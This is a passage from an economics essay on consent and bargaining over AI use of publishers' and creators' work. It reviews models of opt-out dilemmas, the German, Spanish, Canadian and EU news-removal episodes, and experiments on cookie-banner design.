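Sometimes the principal has to pay a few agents to win over the rest, a tactic known as divide and conquer. In Segal's account of a 1991 model by Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, a monopolist signs exclusive contracts with some customers to keep a rival out. Suppose each of three customers would save 10 if the rival entered, and the monopolist earns 6 from each if the rival stays out. The rival can cover its costs only by selling to all three. The monopolist pays one customer 11 to sign, which keeps the rival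 out and leaves the monopolist with 7 of its 18 in profit. Together, the customers lose 30 in savings and receive only 11.

*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 2000) stresses, however, that such contracts are normally too expensive to be profitable. One condition for profitability is that a rival can't operate below a certain scale.

The platform in the table doesn't need to pay anybody, because staying is always better for each publisher. But suppose the only publisher to stay would earn 90 instead of 110, perhaps because few people use AI answers based on a single source. If everyone had left, no publisher would want to return alone, since it would earn 90 instead of 95. The platform could then pay a few publishers slightly more than 5 each to return. Once enough had returned to make the answers useful, the others would be better off returning without payment.

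Liu cites trade-press reports from September 2026 that Google pays about a hundred invited publishers when an AI answer draws on their work. Google may be trying to divide publishers, or it may just be paying for content that is hard to replace. The publishers' names are not public, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. In *Private contracting with externalities*, Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017) find that divide and conquer can work when everyone sees the offers, but that it fails with private offers if an agent who receives an unexpected offer doesn't change its beliefs about what the others were offered.

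### Paying people to agree

A paid opt-in can lead to the same kind of trap. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, model a platform that gives creators part of its AI revenue if they let its AI use their work. A creator agrees if that part is larger than the share of users' attention she would get by refusing.

Suppose three creators receive 20%, 40% and 40% of attention, and the platform offers 35% of its AI revenue to those who share their work. The smallest creator agrees, because 35% is more than her 20%. Her work feeds an AI that competes with the other two, whose shares fall from 40% to about 33%. That is below 35%, so one of them agrees, and then the other does too.

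If the AI's output is as good as all the shared work added together, it takes half the attention. The creators now earn 10, 20 and 20 from their own work and receive 3.5, 7 and 7 from the AI revenue. Their totals are 13.5, 27 and 27, less than when they started. This example holds total attention and the quality of the creators' work fixed, whereas the full model lets both change. Although all three creators agreed knowingly, were paid and faced no penalty from the platform for refusing, each creator's decision to share made withholding less attractive to the others.

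Payment can also change what creators do for a living. Luo and colleagues model a marketplace, such as a stock-photo site, that sells both creators' work and AI-generated work. If creators must allow unpaid training on their work in order to sell there, the marketplace has to protect the sales of the weaker of two creators, because she would otherwise leave and take her data with her. If the marketplace has to pay for training data and allow an opt-out, it can raise the price of creators' work until nobody buys hers, and she stays as a supplier of training data. Both creators earn more than in the first case, but consumers are worse off.

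*When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) models the effort of opting out as a fixed cost, κ. A publisher of quality θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, earns r(1 − e)θ if it lets an AI search engine crawl its site, where e is the fraction of a page's value that the engine keeps. If it blocks the engine, it earns ωθ − κ, where ω is what it can earn elsewhere per unit of quality, for instance from subscriptions.

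With r = 10, ω = 6 and κ = 1, which are again invented values, the best publisher earns 5.5 by staying if the engine keeps 45% of the value. It could earn 6 elsewhere, but opting out costs 1, so it stays. In what Peyronnet calls the dead zone, here from 40% to 50%, other sources of income pay better, but not by enough to cover the cost of opting out. Above 50% the best publishers leave first, because they earn the most elsewhere and pay the same fixed cost as everyone else. If the engine keeps 60%, every publisher with a quality above 0.5 leaves.

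This model leaves out the publishers' dilemma because a publisher's income doesn't depend on what the others choose. It still shows how a modest cost of opting out can keep every publisher from doing so.

### When other people's data gives yours away

Individuals face a similar problem with personal data. Suppose Anna and Ben are siblings who each value keeping a family illness private at 10. If neither shares data, a platform learns nothing about the illness. But if Ben shares his, the platform can guess most of what it wants to know about Anna, and refusing protects privacy worth only 2 to her. She will then sell her data for anything above 2, although she still values keeping the illness private at 10.

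If each expects the other to share, both sell for slightly more than 2. Suppose each sibling's information is worth 6 to the platform. It gains 12 and pays a little over 4, while Anna and Ben lose privacy worth 20 to them. It would have been better overall if neither had sold, but neither sibling could achieve that alone.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) presents a general model of this mechanism. When other people's data has already revealed much about you, you have less reason to protect your own, so the price of data falls and people share too much. Under some conditions in the model, shutting down the data market would make people better off overall. Competition between platforms doesn't fix the problem and may make it worse, but having a mediator handle the data sharing can help.

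A monopoly can collect too much data even when it must obtain consent and consumers fully understand the consequences of giving it. In the model in *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities* (Choi, Jeon and Kim, 2019), this happens because people who agree let the monopoly infer more about those who don't, and users fail to coordinate. A low price for data or a high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that people don't value their privacy.

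The argument is strongest when a company wants to draw inferences about people. It is weaker when someone worries that a model might repeat one of her private messages word for word. Refusing to let her data be used for training may prevent that even if all her friends allow theirs to be used, provided the message appears nowhere else in the training data.

### The case for the platform

A price of zero doesn't prove that one side is exploiting the other. Suppose AI answers are worth 3 to a publisher, because they send it readers, and 3 to the platform. The gains are equal, so two sides with equal bargaining power would agree on no payment, even without a tie. Singh and Scott Morton, who argue that Google's later conduct was unlawful, accept that the original exchange of crawling for search traffic benefited both sides.

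Google argues that AI Overviews work in a similar way. According to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), it says the answers make searching easier, so people search more and follow the links to publishers. Earlier studies largely support the idea that news aggregators can increase publishers' traffic, but AI answers may be different because they can replace the article instead of just advertising it. ICLE's *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, a white paper from a law-and-economics think tank, concedes that early evidence supports publishers' complaints more than it did in the disputes over snippets and links.

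Cohen and Davies accept that putting AI into search may also improve the product. It also saves money. Liu notes that Google uses one index for both search and AI, and that a single condition spares it from negotiating with millions of sites. If AI use of a small blog creates a gain of 2 but a contract costs 3 to negotiate, the two sides will never sign one, but an opt-out lets the use go ahead without it. This argument is weaker if payment can be automatic, and *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* describes systems from Cloudflare and Amazon that let publishers charge AI crawlers for access.

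These benefits don't explain why a publisher that refuses AI use should also lose its snippet. Google can run one index and still record which sites have opted out. According to Singh and Scott Morton, documents from Google's US antitrust case show that the company considered letting publishers refuse training while staying fully indexed.

Google complained to the CMA that publishers would free-ride by refusing training while keeping the traffic, and this objection is harder to answer. Suppose there are 100 publishers, and each one that allows training improves the AI enough to bring every publisher extra traffic worth 0.05. Allowing training costs a publisher 1. Each publisher gains only 0.05 from its own contribution, so it refuses and hopes that the others agree. If they all refuse, they gain nothing. If they all agreed, each would gain 5 at a cost of 1, so a platform that made training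 a condition of taking part would leave every publisher 4 better off than if all refused. Luo and colleagues also assume that creators who could opt out and were not paid would have no reason to share.

This is the reverse of the publishers' dilemma. Too many publishers agree when each agreement harms the others, and too few agree when it helps them. Segal's model covers both cases. Which one applies to AI training depends on whether better models bring publishers more readers or replace more visits to their sites.

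Even if free-riding is a real problem, the right price need not be zero. The platform could pay publishers enough to cover the cost of allowing training, and it could afford to if the training is as valuable as the platform claims.

Publishers can accuse AI companies of free-riding too, because somebody has to pay for the reporting that AI answers use. Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, shows how a platform that gives too little weight to future content may send back too little traffic to sustain that content. In Peyronnet's model, a short-sighted search engine can take so much that publishers stop replacing old pages and the open web dies out. Under some conditions, competition between engines brings that outcome closer, so breaking up a dominant platform would not necessarily help. In a model by Yang and Zhang, described in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026), generous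 rules on free training can benefit society when data is plentiful but backfire when new human work is scarce.

### What has to be measured

A publisher that does not use an opt-out could fit almost any of these models. It may profit from AI answers, fear a penalty in search, or think that opting out alone would achieve nothing. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what AI use costs the publisher, what it would lose by refusing alone, and what it would earn if others refused too.

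To estimate what it would lose by opting out alone, a publisher can do so for a few months and compare its traffic with that of similar sites. In the table, that loss is the difference between 80 and 65. But the publisher cannot measure the 95 on its own, because that outcome occurs only if the other publishers opt out too.

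## When news left Google and Facebook: Germany, Spain, Canada and a European test

In the autumn of 2014 Axel Springer, the publisher of the German daily *Bild*, limited Google to showing headlines from four of its websites to see how much traffic the sites would lose, and gave up after two weeks. That December Google closed Google News in Spain for seven and a half years. More recently, Google hid European news from some of its users and Meta blocked news in Canada, which showed what happens to the platforms when they go without news.

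These disputes concerned links and snippets, and were mostly about money. According to Calzada and Gil (2016), in a draft of *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, most publishers wanted Google to list them and pay them for it. In an early case they describe, Belgian newspapers sued Google and won rulings in 2006 and 2007 that it could not link to their articles without consent. An appeals court upheld the rulings in 2011. Although the publishers could now refuse to be listed, they soon asked Google to list them again, and in 2012 they settled and gave up further legal action.

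### Germany: a right that publishers gave away

Germany's press-publisher right took effect on 1 August 2013. It gave news publishers a legal right over online reuse of their articles, separate from the author's copyright. Search engines and similar services now needed a publisher's permission to show more than "individual words or very short text excerpts", and the publisher could charge for permission, refuse it or grant it for free. Parliament had added the exception for short excerpts shortly before the vote, and there was no agreement on whether it covered an ordinary snippet.

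In 2013, Google told German publishers that they would have to opt in to stay in Google News, and that opting in meant waiving payment. Becker (2014), in *German publishers vs. Google*, describes this as a choice between losing licence fees and losing readers. Most publishers opted in. They included the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, two of the country's biggest dailies, according to Nieman Lab's *The fight to get Google to pay for news continues in Europe* (2014).

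The holdouts acted through VG Media, a collecting society that managed the rights of about 200 publishers, including Springer. In 2014 VG Media sued Google for using extracts and preview images without paying. That October, Google replied in a blog post that it would show only a headline and a link for VG Media's members. It said it regretted the lawsuit because every publisher had always been able to decide whether and how its content appeared. Google also said it sent German news sites more than half a billion clicks a month, and cited an American newspaper association's estimate that each click was worth 12 to 16 cents. That comes to €60 million to €80 million a month.

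VG Media backed down around 23 October, when the shorter listings were due to begin. Kennedy (2014) reports in *German digital publishers agree to allow Google to display news snippets* that VG Media granted Google "free consent", while saying that its members had bowed to Google's market power and feared bankruptcies. It complained to Becker of "extortion". 9to5Google quotes Google's spokesperson, who was pleased that most VG Media publishers had joined the others "in agreeing that we can continue to display snippets".

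Both sides were describing the same licence. VG Media had agreed to it in writing, so nobody had to infer consent from silence, and the only dispute was whether that consent counted. Google had a decent answer to the charge of extortion. The publishers had claimed in court that it was using their extracts unlawfully, and it had stopped using them. A German media blogger quoted by Becker mocked them for then complaining about that too. But the publishers had never asked for bare headlines. They wanted Google to pay for extracts, which it did not offer to do. In Enoch's terms, they agreed to free extracts rather than none, which shows little about whether they would have agreed to free extracts rather than paid ones.

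### Springer's two weeks

Like the other publishers, Springer licensed Bild.de to Google for free, but it withheld the free licence from four other sites: the daily Welt.de and three magazine sites about cars, sport and computers. A spokeswoman told Becker that the company wanted to "identify and document the potential losses", and called the four an interesting cross section of its portfolio. From 23 October, Google showed only headlines for these sites.

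On 5 November Springer gave up, saying that traffic from Google's search results had fallen by 40% and from Google News by 80%. Firstpost's *Germany's top news publisher Axel Springer bows to Google* (2014) reports that its chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, said the company would have "shot ourselves out of the market" by continuing. Springer put the damage at more than a million euros a year for each brand, according to Softpedia's *German Publisher Axel Springer Finally Agrees to Let Google Use Snippets*.

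Springer wanted to document a loss to show courts and regulators, so it had an incentive to present the worst figures. But Google didn't dispute them, and its spokesman said the decision showed how much Google contributed to publishers' economic success. Both companies agreed that Google sent Springer many readers, but they disagreed about what that implied.

In an independent estimate, Calzada and Gil (2020), in the published version of *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, found that visits to Springer's sites fell by 8%. This is much smaller than Springer's figures but does not contradict them, because it is a share of all visits, while Springer's are shares of the traffic from Google search and Google News. Suppose a site gets 1,000 visits a day, including 200 from Google search and 10 from Google News. If search traffic falls by 40%, the site loses 80 visits, or 8% of its total. If it also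 loses 8 of its Google News visits, that is less than 1% of the total.

The one-fifth share is only an illustration. Search engines supplied an average of 26% of visits to the German news sites sampled in the 2016 draft, so a 40% fall in search traffic would cut total visits by about 10%.

Another reason 8% may be too low for the sites that actually refused is that Calzada and Gil measured all the sites Springer controlled. The draft included ten, but Google had shortened the listings of only four. The average fall in the draft was 7%, so if the other six sites lost nothing, the four must have lost about 17% on average. But the draft also found a 7% fall in direct visits, by people who typed in the address or started from an empty browser. A shorter search listing should not reduce those visits, at least not within two weeks. Perhaps seeing a news site in Google reminds people to visit it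 later, or perhaps something else was reducing Springer's traffic at the same time. With only two weeks of data, it's hard to tell.

Calzada and Gil found no significant fall across all the VG Media sites they counted as having opted out. This doesn't show that refusing was harmless, because by Kennedy's and Becker's accounts, most of those publishers had granted free licences by the end of October and so weren't refusing for much of the period.

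Springer's rivals kept their extracts and pictures. A searcher who saw a bare headline from Welt.de next to a full entry from another newspaper could easily click on the other one, and Calzada and Gil think this may explain part of the loss. If so, Springer's figures measure the loss from refusing alone. Each publisher might have lost less if they had all refused together, but this was never tested in Germany.

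### Refusing a smaller platform

VG Media had also asked companies other than Google to pay. In August 2014 the German portals GMX, Web.de and T-Online removed articles by VG Media's members altogether. *Competing for Attention on Information Platforms* (Meyer, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2022) studied how this affected local newspapers. It compared 57 members with 83 local outlets that did not belong to VG Media, using audited counts of monthly visits from the 18 months before the law passed and the 18 months after the removal.

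On average, removal did not change an outlet's traffic. But larger outlets lost visits relative to smaller ones, as did outlets that covered many subjects. Meyer and colleagues' explanation is that, on a crowded page, a well-known name attracts readers who would otherwise have gone straight to a smaller paper. Removal therefore reduces the well-known paper's traffic most and may even increase the smaller one's.

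Other things could have changed in the 17 months between the two periods. Still, Meyer and colleagues detected no loss for the average local paper after complete removal from three portals, whereas two weeks of shorter listings on Google were enough to make one of Europe's largest publishers give in. The effect depends on how many readers rely on the platform, and far fewer seem to have relied on the portals than on Google.

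### A right that could not be enforced

VG Media's lawsuit continued for years. In *Judgment in Case C-299/17* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that German courts must disregard the press-publisher right because Germany had not notified the European Commission of the draft law, as EU rules required for laws aimed specifically at online services. Even the Commission had thought notification unnecessary in this case, according to Wolters Kluwer's *VG Media/Google*, a legal commentary.

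So the publishers had given away a right they could never have enforced against Google. They didn't know that in 2014, and the court ruled on a formality unrelated to whether Google should pay. But the ruling makes their position look even weaker in hindsight, because they would have received nothing even if they had held out and lost traffic for five years.

The publishers' complaints about Google's market power also failed. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, accepted the shorter listings in 2015. A Berlin court found that Google did not abuse its market power by asking to use snippets for free. CMS's *Google darf unentgeltliche Nutzung von Snippets fordern* reports that the court saw search as a "win-win" arrangement, in which Google earned advertising money and publishers gained traffic, and thought a fee would upset the balance. In 2019 the EU adopted its own publishers'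 right, which lasts two years instead of Germany's one.

### Spain: a fee that nobody could waive

Spanish lawmakers, perhaps because they had watched German publishers give their right away one after another, wrote a law that ruled this out. From January 2015, anyone who posted links to news articles with extracts had to pay a fee, which publishers could not waive. Calzada and Gil's draft explains that an optional fee would have let some publishers make private deals with Google and put their competitors at a disadvantage.

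This directly addressed the publishers' dilemma, because the law barred newspapers from undercutting each other by letting Google have their articles for free. AEDE, which represented the large newspapers, had lobbied for the fee. Another publishers' association, AEEPP, opposed it, and Spain's competition regulator wanted changes.

But the law applied only to those who used the links, and Google could stop using them. On 11 December 2014 it announced that it would close Google News in Spain five days later. According to *Google News shuts down in Spain rather than pay publishers* (Shackleton, 2014), Google called the fee unsustainable because the service carried no advertising and made no money. Nieman Lab (2014) put the penalty for not paying at almost $750,000. Google also said it would remove Spanish publishers from Google News in other countries.

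AEDE and other associations soon urged the government to negotiate, and some of AEDE's large members announced that they would give up the payment. They couldn't, because the law was written so that publishers could not waive their right to it. Such a rule protects publishers from being pressured into a waiver, but it also stops those who would willingly agree to one. It bound small websites that welcomed readers from Google News as well as large newspapers like El País.

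Under the EU's new copyright directive, Spain replaced the law in November 2021 with rules that let publishers negotiate directly with platforms. Google News came back on 22 June 2022 (Owen, 2022).

The closure removed only a separate page of headlines that people visited to see the day's news. Google Search kept working in Spain, and Search Engine Roundtable noted on the day of the closure that Google's news tab still listed Spanish newspapers. Any loss that followed is therefore smaller than a newspaper should expect if it used noindex and vanished from Google altogether.

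### Two ways of measuring the Spanish closure

A newspaper's traffic rises and falls for many reasons, so Calzada and Gil used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change that would probably have happened without the closure. Suppose Spanish and Italian sites each get 1,000 visits a day in the autumn. By spring, the Italian sites, which still have Google News, get 1,100 and the Spanish sites get 990. If the Spanish sites had grown like the Italian ones, they would also have reached 1,100. The estimated effect of the closure is therefore a loss of 110 visits a day, or 10% of the expected traffic, whereas comparing the Spanish sites only with their own earlier traffic would show a loss of 10.

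The closure cut daily visits to Spanish news outlets by an estimated 8% to 14%, based on data from about 50 of them, with French and Italian outlets for comparison. The loss grew over the first six weeks. VoxEU's *News aggregators and the reform of the copyright legislation in Europe* reports that lower-ranked outlets lost more, that sports and regional outlets lost the most, and that business outlets had no measurable loss. Advertising revenue also fell.

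The method's weak point is the comparison country. In January 2015, a few weeks after the closure, gunmen attacked the offices of the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris, and French news sites had a surge of visitors unrelated to Google. In the 2016 draft, which relied on French outlets, the estimated Spanish loss fell from about 20% in the simplest version to 11% once Calzada and Gil allowed for a separate French trend. Adding Italy was a sensible improvement, but the range of 8% to 14% still depends on how well France and Italy stand in for Spain.

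Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, avoided the problem by comparing Spaniards with other Spaniards. They used browsing records that users of Microsoft products had agreed to share for research. They built what they call a synthetic control group by pairing each of 2,317 Google News users with someone who hadn't used the service.

They paired people by what they read after the closure, when nobody had Google News. Suppose that in February Marta and Luis each view 100 pages of news a month, with a similar mix of subjects and similar use of search. They probably have about the same appetite for news. In November, when Marta had Google News and Luis didn't use it, Luis also viewed 100 pages, but Marta viewed about 120, roughly 110 of them on publishers' own sites and the rest on Google News itself. Google News therefore added about 20 pages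 a month to Marta's reading, which she lost when it closed.

Athey and colleagues found that the closure of Google News in Spain reduced its users' total news reading by about 20% on average, and their page views on publishers' sites by about 10%. The 20 largest publishers saw no significant change overall. Smaller publishers had been getting about 26% more page views from these readers while Google News was open than they did after it closed.

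The method assumes that using Google News doesn't permanently change a person's habits. If years of browsing headlines had made Marta a keener reader, some of that effect would have lasted after the closure, and comparing her with Luis would be misleading. Athey and colleagues left out the first three weeks after the closure to let habits settle, and found no sign that the two groups drifted apart later. They also got similar results when they matched people on their reading before the closure. Microsoft Research supported the work. Because Microsoft competes with Google in search, someone suspicious of that support would not have expected a result favorable to Google News.

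Athey and colleagues describe their estimate as almost identical to the 11% in Calzada and Gil's draft, but the denominators differ again. The 10% is a fall among people who used Google News, while Calzada and Gil measured visits by everybody. If Google News users made up a third of a newspaper's audience, a 10% fall among them would reduce its total by only about 3%. So Calzada and Gil found a considerably larger effect. They suggest that Google News readers may have passed stories on to friends, but the comparison between countries may also have picked up something besides the closure. The direction of the effect seems safe, and so does the finding that small outlets lost more than large ones, because both teams found it with different data. The size of the effect on a whole newspaper is much less certain.

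### Who paid for the refusal

Athey and colleagues also show why the large newspapers might have liked the law. When Google News was open, its users read more articles but visited publishers' front pages less, since Google News had already shown them the headlines. For the 20 largest publishers these effects cancelled out, so their total page views held steady. But front pages bring in a large share of advertising revenue, so a large newspaper could reasonably feel that Google was taking something from it.

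A small outlet faced no such trade-off. With Google News, it got about 45% more article views and about as many front-page visits as without it. After the closure, readers relied on the outlets they already knew. They read less breaking news and less about subjects their favourite newspapers covered badly.

How much a newspaper lost by refusing Google News therefore depended heavily on how well known it was. Obscure newspapers lost readers who would never have thought to type in their addresses, while a famous one could lose the listing with little effect. The large newspapers had campaigned for the Spanish law, but the small ones suffered most of the harm.

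This appears to conflict with the German results, where smaller outlets lost least. But every outlet in Spain lost Google News at once, while the German portals removed only some outlets and kept showing their rivals. Meyer and colleagues also studied only local newspapers, so a "large" outlet in their data might be a small one in Spain. Neither study alone is enough to tell a small publisher that refusing always does a lot of harm, or always does little.

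### What Google lost without European news

All these figures measure what publishers lose. In the previous section's bargaining model, the platform could demand free use because it would lose little without the publisher, but outsiders can rarely see what a real platform loses.

In November 2024 Google began a test that removed results from EU news publishers for 1% of its users in several EU countries, including Italy, Spain and Poland. It had planned to include France but held back after a court there intervened. In March 2025 Google reported that removing the news had not changed its advertising revenue from Search, and that people in the test had used Search about 0.8% less. It concluded that European news had no measurable value to its advertising business.

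The German and European figures show very unequal losses. Springer lost about 8% of its visits when Google only shortened some of Springer's listings, while Google lost less than 1% of its use when it removed every newspaper in the EU. Removing a single newspaper would affect Google far less.

However, Google ran the test itself while negotiating with publishers over what it owed them under the EU's press-publisher right, so it stood to benefit from a low number. The design also made a low number more likely. Someone who can't find a story on Google one afternoon will probably use Google again the next morning, and a test lasting a few months can't show whether people would gradually switch to another search engine if the news never came back. Few companies want to advertise next to a search for an election result or a plane crash, so advertising revenue understates how much people value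 news in a search engine. The test also removed links, so it did not measure what newspapers' reporting is worth as material for AI answers.

### Canada: Meta leaves and Google pays

In June 2023 Canada's parliament passed the Online News Act, which required the largest platforms to bargain with news organisations over payment. Meta refused, and from August 2023 it blocked news on Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada. Outlets could no longer reach Canadian readers there, and users could not share links to their articles.

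The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group based at McGill University and the University of Toronto, measured the effects a year later. Canadian news outlets had lost about 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. They did not make up the loss on other platforms, and their total engagement on social media was down by about 43%. Almost a third of the local outlets that had been active on social media had stopped posting.

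Engagement means likes, comments and shares, so these aren't losses of visits or income. If a local news site had received 15% of its visits from Facebook and those visits fell in line with engagement, it would lose about 13% of its traffic, close to the top of Calzada and Gil's range for Spain. A site that had built its whole audience on Facebook would lose most of its readers. Many small Canadian outlets had done this because it was cheap and their readers were already there.

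Meta seems to have lost very little. At the end of August 2023, Reuters reported estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb that Canadians were using Facebook about as often and for about as long as before the block. The estimates cover only the first month, but they come from outside Meta, which makes them a useful check on Google's figures from Europe. The Observatory also found that most Canadians did not know about the block and that people continued to discuss the news on Facebook, partly by posting screenshots of articles, so Meta kept much of the discussion without the links that sent readers to publishers.

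Google instead responded to the same law by agreeing to pay Canadian news organisations C$100 million a year, and it continued to list them. In 2013, it had made a similar deal in France, putting €60 million into a fund for digital publishing while publishers dropped their demand for a link fee. These payments would be hard to explain if news were worth nothing to Google. Perhaps it wanted to keep Search useful, or feared that other countries would copy a stricter law. Google paid when a government backed a whole country's publishers, but not when Springer held out almost alone.

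In Canada, Parliament passed a law and Meta responded by blocking news; the outlets themselves hadn't refused anything. A local editor who would happily have stayed on Facebook for free had no way to say so, and neither did many small publishers in Spain. These two episodes can show how much publishers lose when they are shut out, but not which of them were willing to be there. Only the German publishers had a choice of their own, and they signed under protest.

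### From snippets to AI answers

Of these episodes, Springer's most closely resembles the situation an editor faced with the nosnippet tag. Its 40% fall in search traffic is close to the 45% in Google's 2019 research. Both companies had an interest in a high number, so the similarity is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Still, it is reasonable to think that a publisher loses a large part of its Google traffic when it loses the extract.

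The figures are a much poorer guide to what a publisher loses by staying out of only AI answers. Publishers that left Google News lost visits because it had sent them more than it took away. Readers could use an AI answer in place of the article, as they used Google News in place of a publisher's front page.

There are signs of this, though they are weaker than the Spanish evidence. Digital Content Next, an American publishers' lobby, found that Google search traffic to 19 of its members fell by an average of 10% over eight weeks in May and June, according to heise's *Google's AI overviews cause up to 25 percent drop in traffic*. Its chief executive blamed AI Overviews, but the association had no comparison group, and traffic may fall anyway as summer begins. PPC Land reports an estimate that AI Overviews reduce clicks to websites of all kinds in Germany by 265 million a month. Google says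 its AI features send clicks to a wider range of sites.

If AI answers do replace visits, a publisher that uses Google's August 2026 switch gives up links that few people may click, and it keeps its ordinary extract. Springer's 40% and the Spanish 8% to 14% are therefore not estimates of what it would lose.

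## Experiments on cookie banners, paid refusal and leaving together

Researchers can change one detail of a cookie banner and run it again, which nobody could do with the news disputes. Cookie banners are the notices that ask visitors whether a website may track them. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies remember a login or a shopping basket, and others let advertisers follow a person from site to site.

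EU law requires consent for cookies that a site does not strictly need, and in May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) raised the standard for that consent. By the middle of that year, about 62% of popular websites in the EU displayed a cookie banner. These banners are the easiest form of mass digital consent to study, because people now face the same kind of choice many times a week, on all kinds of sites, and software can record each click.

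In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign visitors to different banners. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so a difference in their answers must come from the banners. If 60% of people accept with one banner and 80% with another, the second design changed the answer of at least 20 people in every 100. Researchers can't tell from the experiment who those people are or which of the two answers is closer to what they want.

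### Ticked and unticked boxes

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments on a German shopping website, with 82,890 visitors between November 2018 and March 2019. German public funders and the US National Science Foundation partly funded the work. The first experiment varied only the position of the cookie banner. 37% of visitors clicked on the banner when it was in the bottom left corner, but only 3% did when it was a thin bar across the top of the page.

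The second experiment kept the banner in that corner and varied the choices across nine designs, with about 36,500 visitors. Some designs listed categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, with a box next to each. Around 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, but fewer than 0.1% of visitors did when they had to tick the boxes themselves.

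In the same experiment, the gap was wider among visitors who didn't ignore the banner, with 83.55% accepting when the boxes were pre-ticked and 0.16% when they were not. Most visitors did ignore it. The pattern also appeared beyond that one shop, in 3 million records from 2,000 websites that the banner supplier Cookiebot gave Utz and colleagues. Acceptance there was 98.84% with pre-ticked boxes and 5.59% with unticked ones.

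Neither design shows how many visitors were willing to accept cookies. Someone who doesn't mind cookies has little reason to tick five boxes to get them, and when Utz and colleagues offered two equally prominent buttons, more people accepted than declined. The unticked design therefore probably understates willingness about as badly as the ticked one overstates it. Both designs mostly measure how many people do nothing, as with the 800 silent website owners in the earlier example.

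A short survey suggests why some people accept. Of 61 respondents who had clicked on the banner, 44 said it was distracting them from the site, and 16 thought the site wouldn't work unless they clicked. Of 94 people asked what would happen if they clicked "Decline", 28 expected to be shut out, although the shop stayed open to everybody. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, but the answers show that people can fear a penalty for refusing even when the company imposes none.

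### Hiding the "reject" button

Many websites let visitors refuse but make it slower than accepting. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined 680 of the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK, all of which used one of the five leading banner suppliers. They checked three minimum conditions that they drew from European law:

- the visitor consents through a clear act, such as clicking a button;
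- rejecting everything takes no more clicks than accepting everything;
- no optional box starts out ticked.

Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and almost a third treated scrolling, simply arriving on the page, or something similar as consent. Banners that listed the companies receiving data named a median of 315. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a separate check of 300 notices on news sites. The researcher found that 297 of them used dark patterns, designs that trick people or steer them towards a particular answer.

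Nouwens and colleagues then tested some of these designs on 40 people in the United States. Each participant installed a browser extension that added banners to the websites they normally visited, and responded to 32 banners. Moving "reject all" off the banner's first page raised acceptance by 22 percentage points when the banner blocked the website and by 23 when it didn't. Listing the purposes or the companies on the first page lowered acceptance by 9 to 20 points. In 93% of cases, participants never went beyond the first page.

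Afterwards the researchers showed participants a chart of their own answers. Eleven at least somewhat disagreed that these matched their ideal privacy settings. One explained, "I didn't want to risk the website not working after that."

The sample was only forty people, most of them young, university-educated and recruited through a computer science mailing list. They probably understood the banners better than most people do. Americans also see fewer banners than Europeans and may react to them differently. The funders included Danish public bodies, the Hewlett Foundation, the US National Science Foundation and Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

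### Do newer experiments agree?

*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) used a similar extension with 563 Americans. Participants first visited 20 websites that the researchers chose, then browsed as usual for a week. Whenever they reached a new site, the extension could show one of six banners at random. Where possible, it passed their answer on to the website, so refusing had a real effect. The Internet Society Foundation and Boston University's Digital Business Institute funded the study.

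The table compares a neutral banner with one that hid "reject all" behind a settings page. The figures are rounded percentages of answers.

| | Chosen sites, neutral | Chosen sites, "reject" hidden | Own browsing, neutral | Own browsing, "reject" hidden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepted all cookies | 65 | 73 | 61 | 66 |
| Rejected all cookies | 24 | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Closed the banner | 8 | 12 | 22 | 24 |
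| Accepted some cookies | 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Hiding the "reject" button removed about three quarters of refusals on the chosen sites and two thirds in ordinary browsing. This confirms the early finding that one extra click stops many people from refusing. But acceptance rose by only 8 and 5 percentage points respectively, much less than Nouwens and colleagues found. Their estimate is uncertain, but even the bottom of its range is about 15 points. One likely reason for the gap is that Farronato's banners had an X in the corner, so people who saw no "reject" button could still close the notice.

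Just over half of the participants believed that closing the banner meant rejecting cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. Their silence doesn't meet Simmons's first condition, because many of them thought they had refused.

Colours and button order changed acceptance by less than 4 percentage points. Utz and colleagues had earlier found that highlighting the "Accept" button on a banner with no other button raised clicks from 39% to 51% on mobile phones. So the early results on hidden options have held up better than those on colour.

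The newer study also counts against the idea that hardly anybody is willing to accept cookies. With a neutral banner, most people accepted everything. After allowing for mistaken beliefs about the X button, Farronato and colleagues estimate that about 62% meant to accept and 30% meant to reject. People also cared what the cookies were for. Among the few who picked individual categories, 83% allowed cookies for preferences and site functions, but only 7% for advertising. A single "accept" button therefore combines uses that some people would accept with uses they would reject, much as Google's controls combine several uses of an article.

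A later version of the study, Lin (2026), in *Designing Consent*, also surveys the original participants, a second American sample and a European sample. Attitudes to privacy and preferences about banners were consistent across the three groups. This makes it less likely that the results are specific to Americans, although the Europeans did not take part in the browsing experiment.

Defaults can also change the price people put on their data. *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* reports an experiment on what people wanted in return for their Facebook data. An opt-out default lowered their valuations by 22% compared with an opt-in. Showing people a price range of $0 to $50 lowered valuations by 37% compared with a range of $50 to $100. If the price people ask depends on how the choice is presented, a company can't treat a low price as proof that they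 don't mind sharing their data.

### Accept tracking or pay

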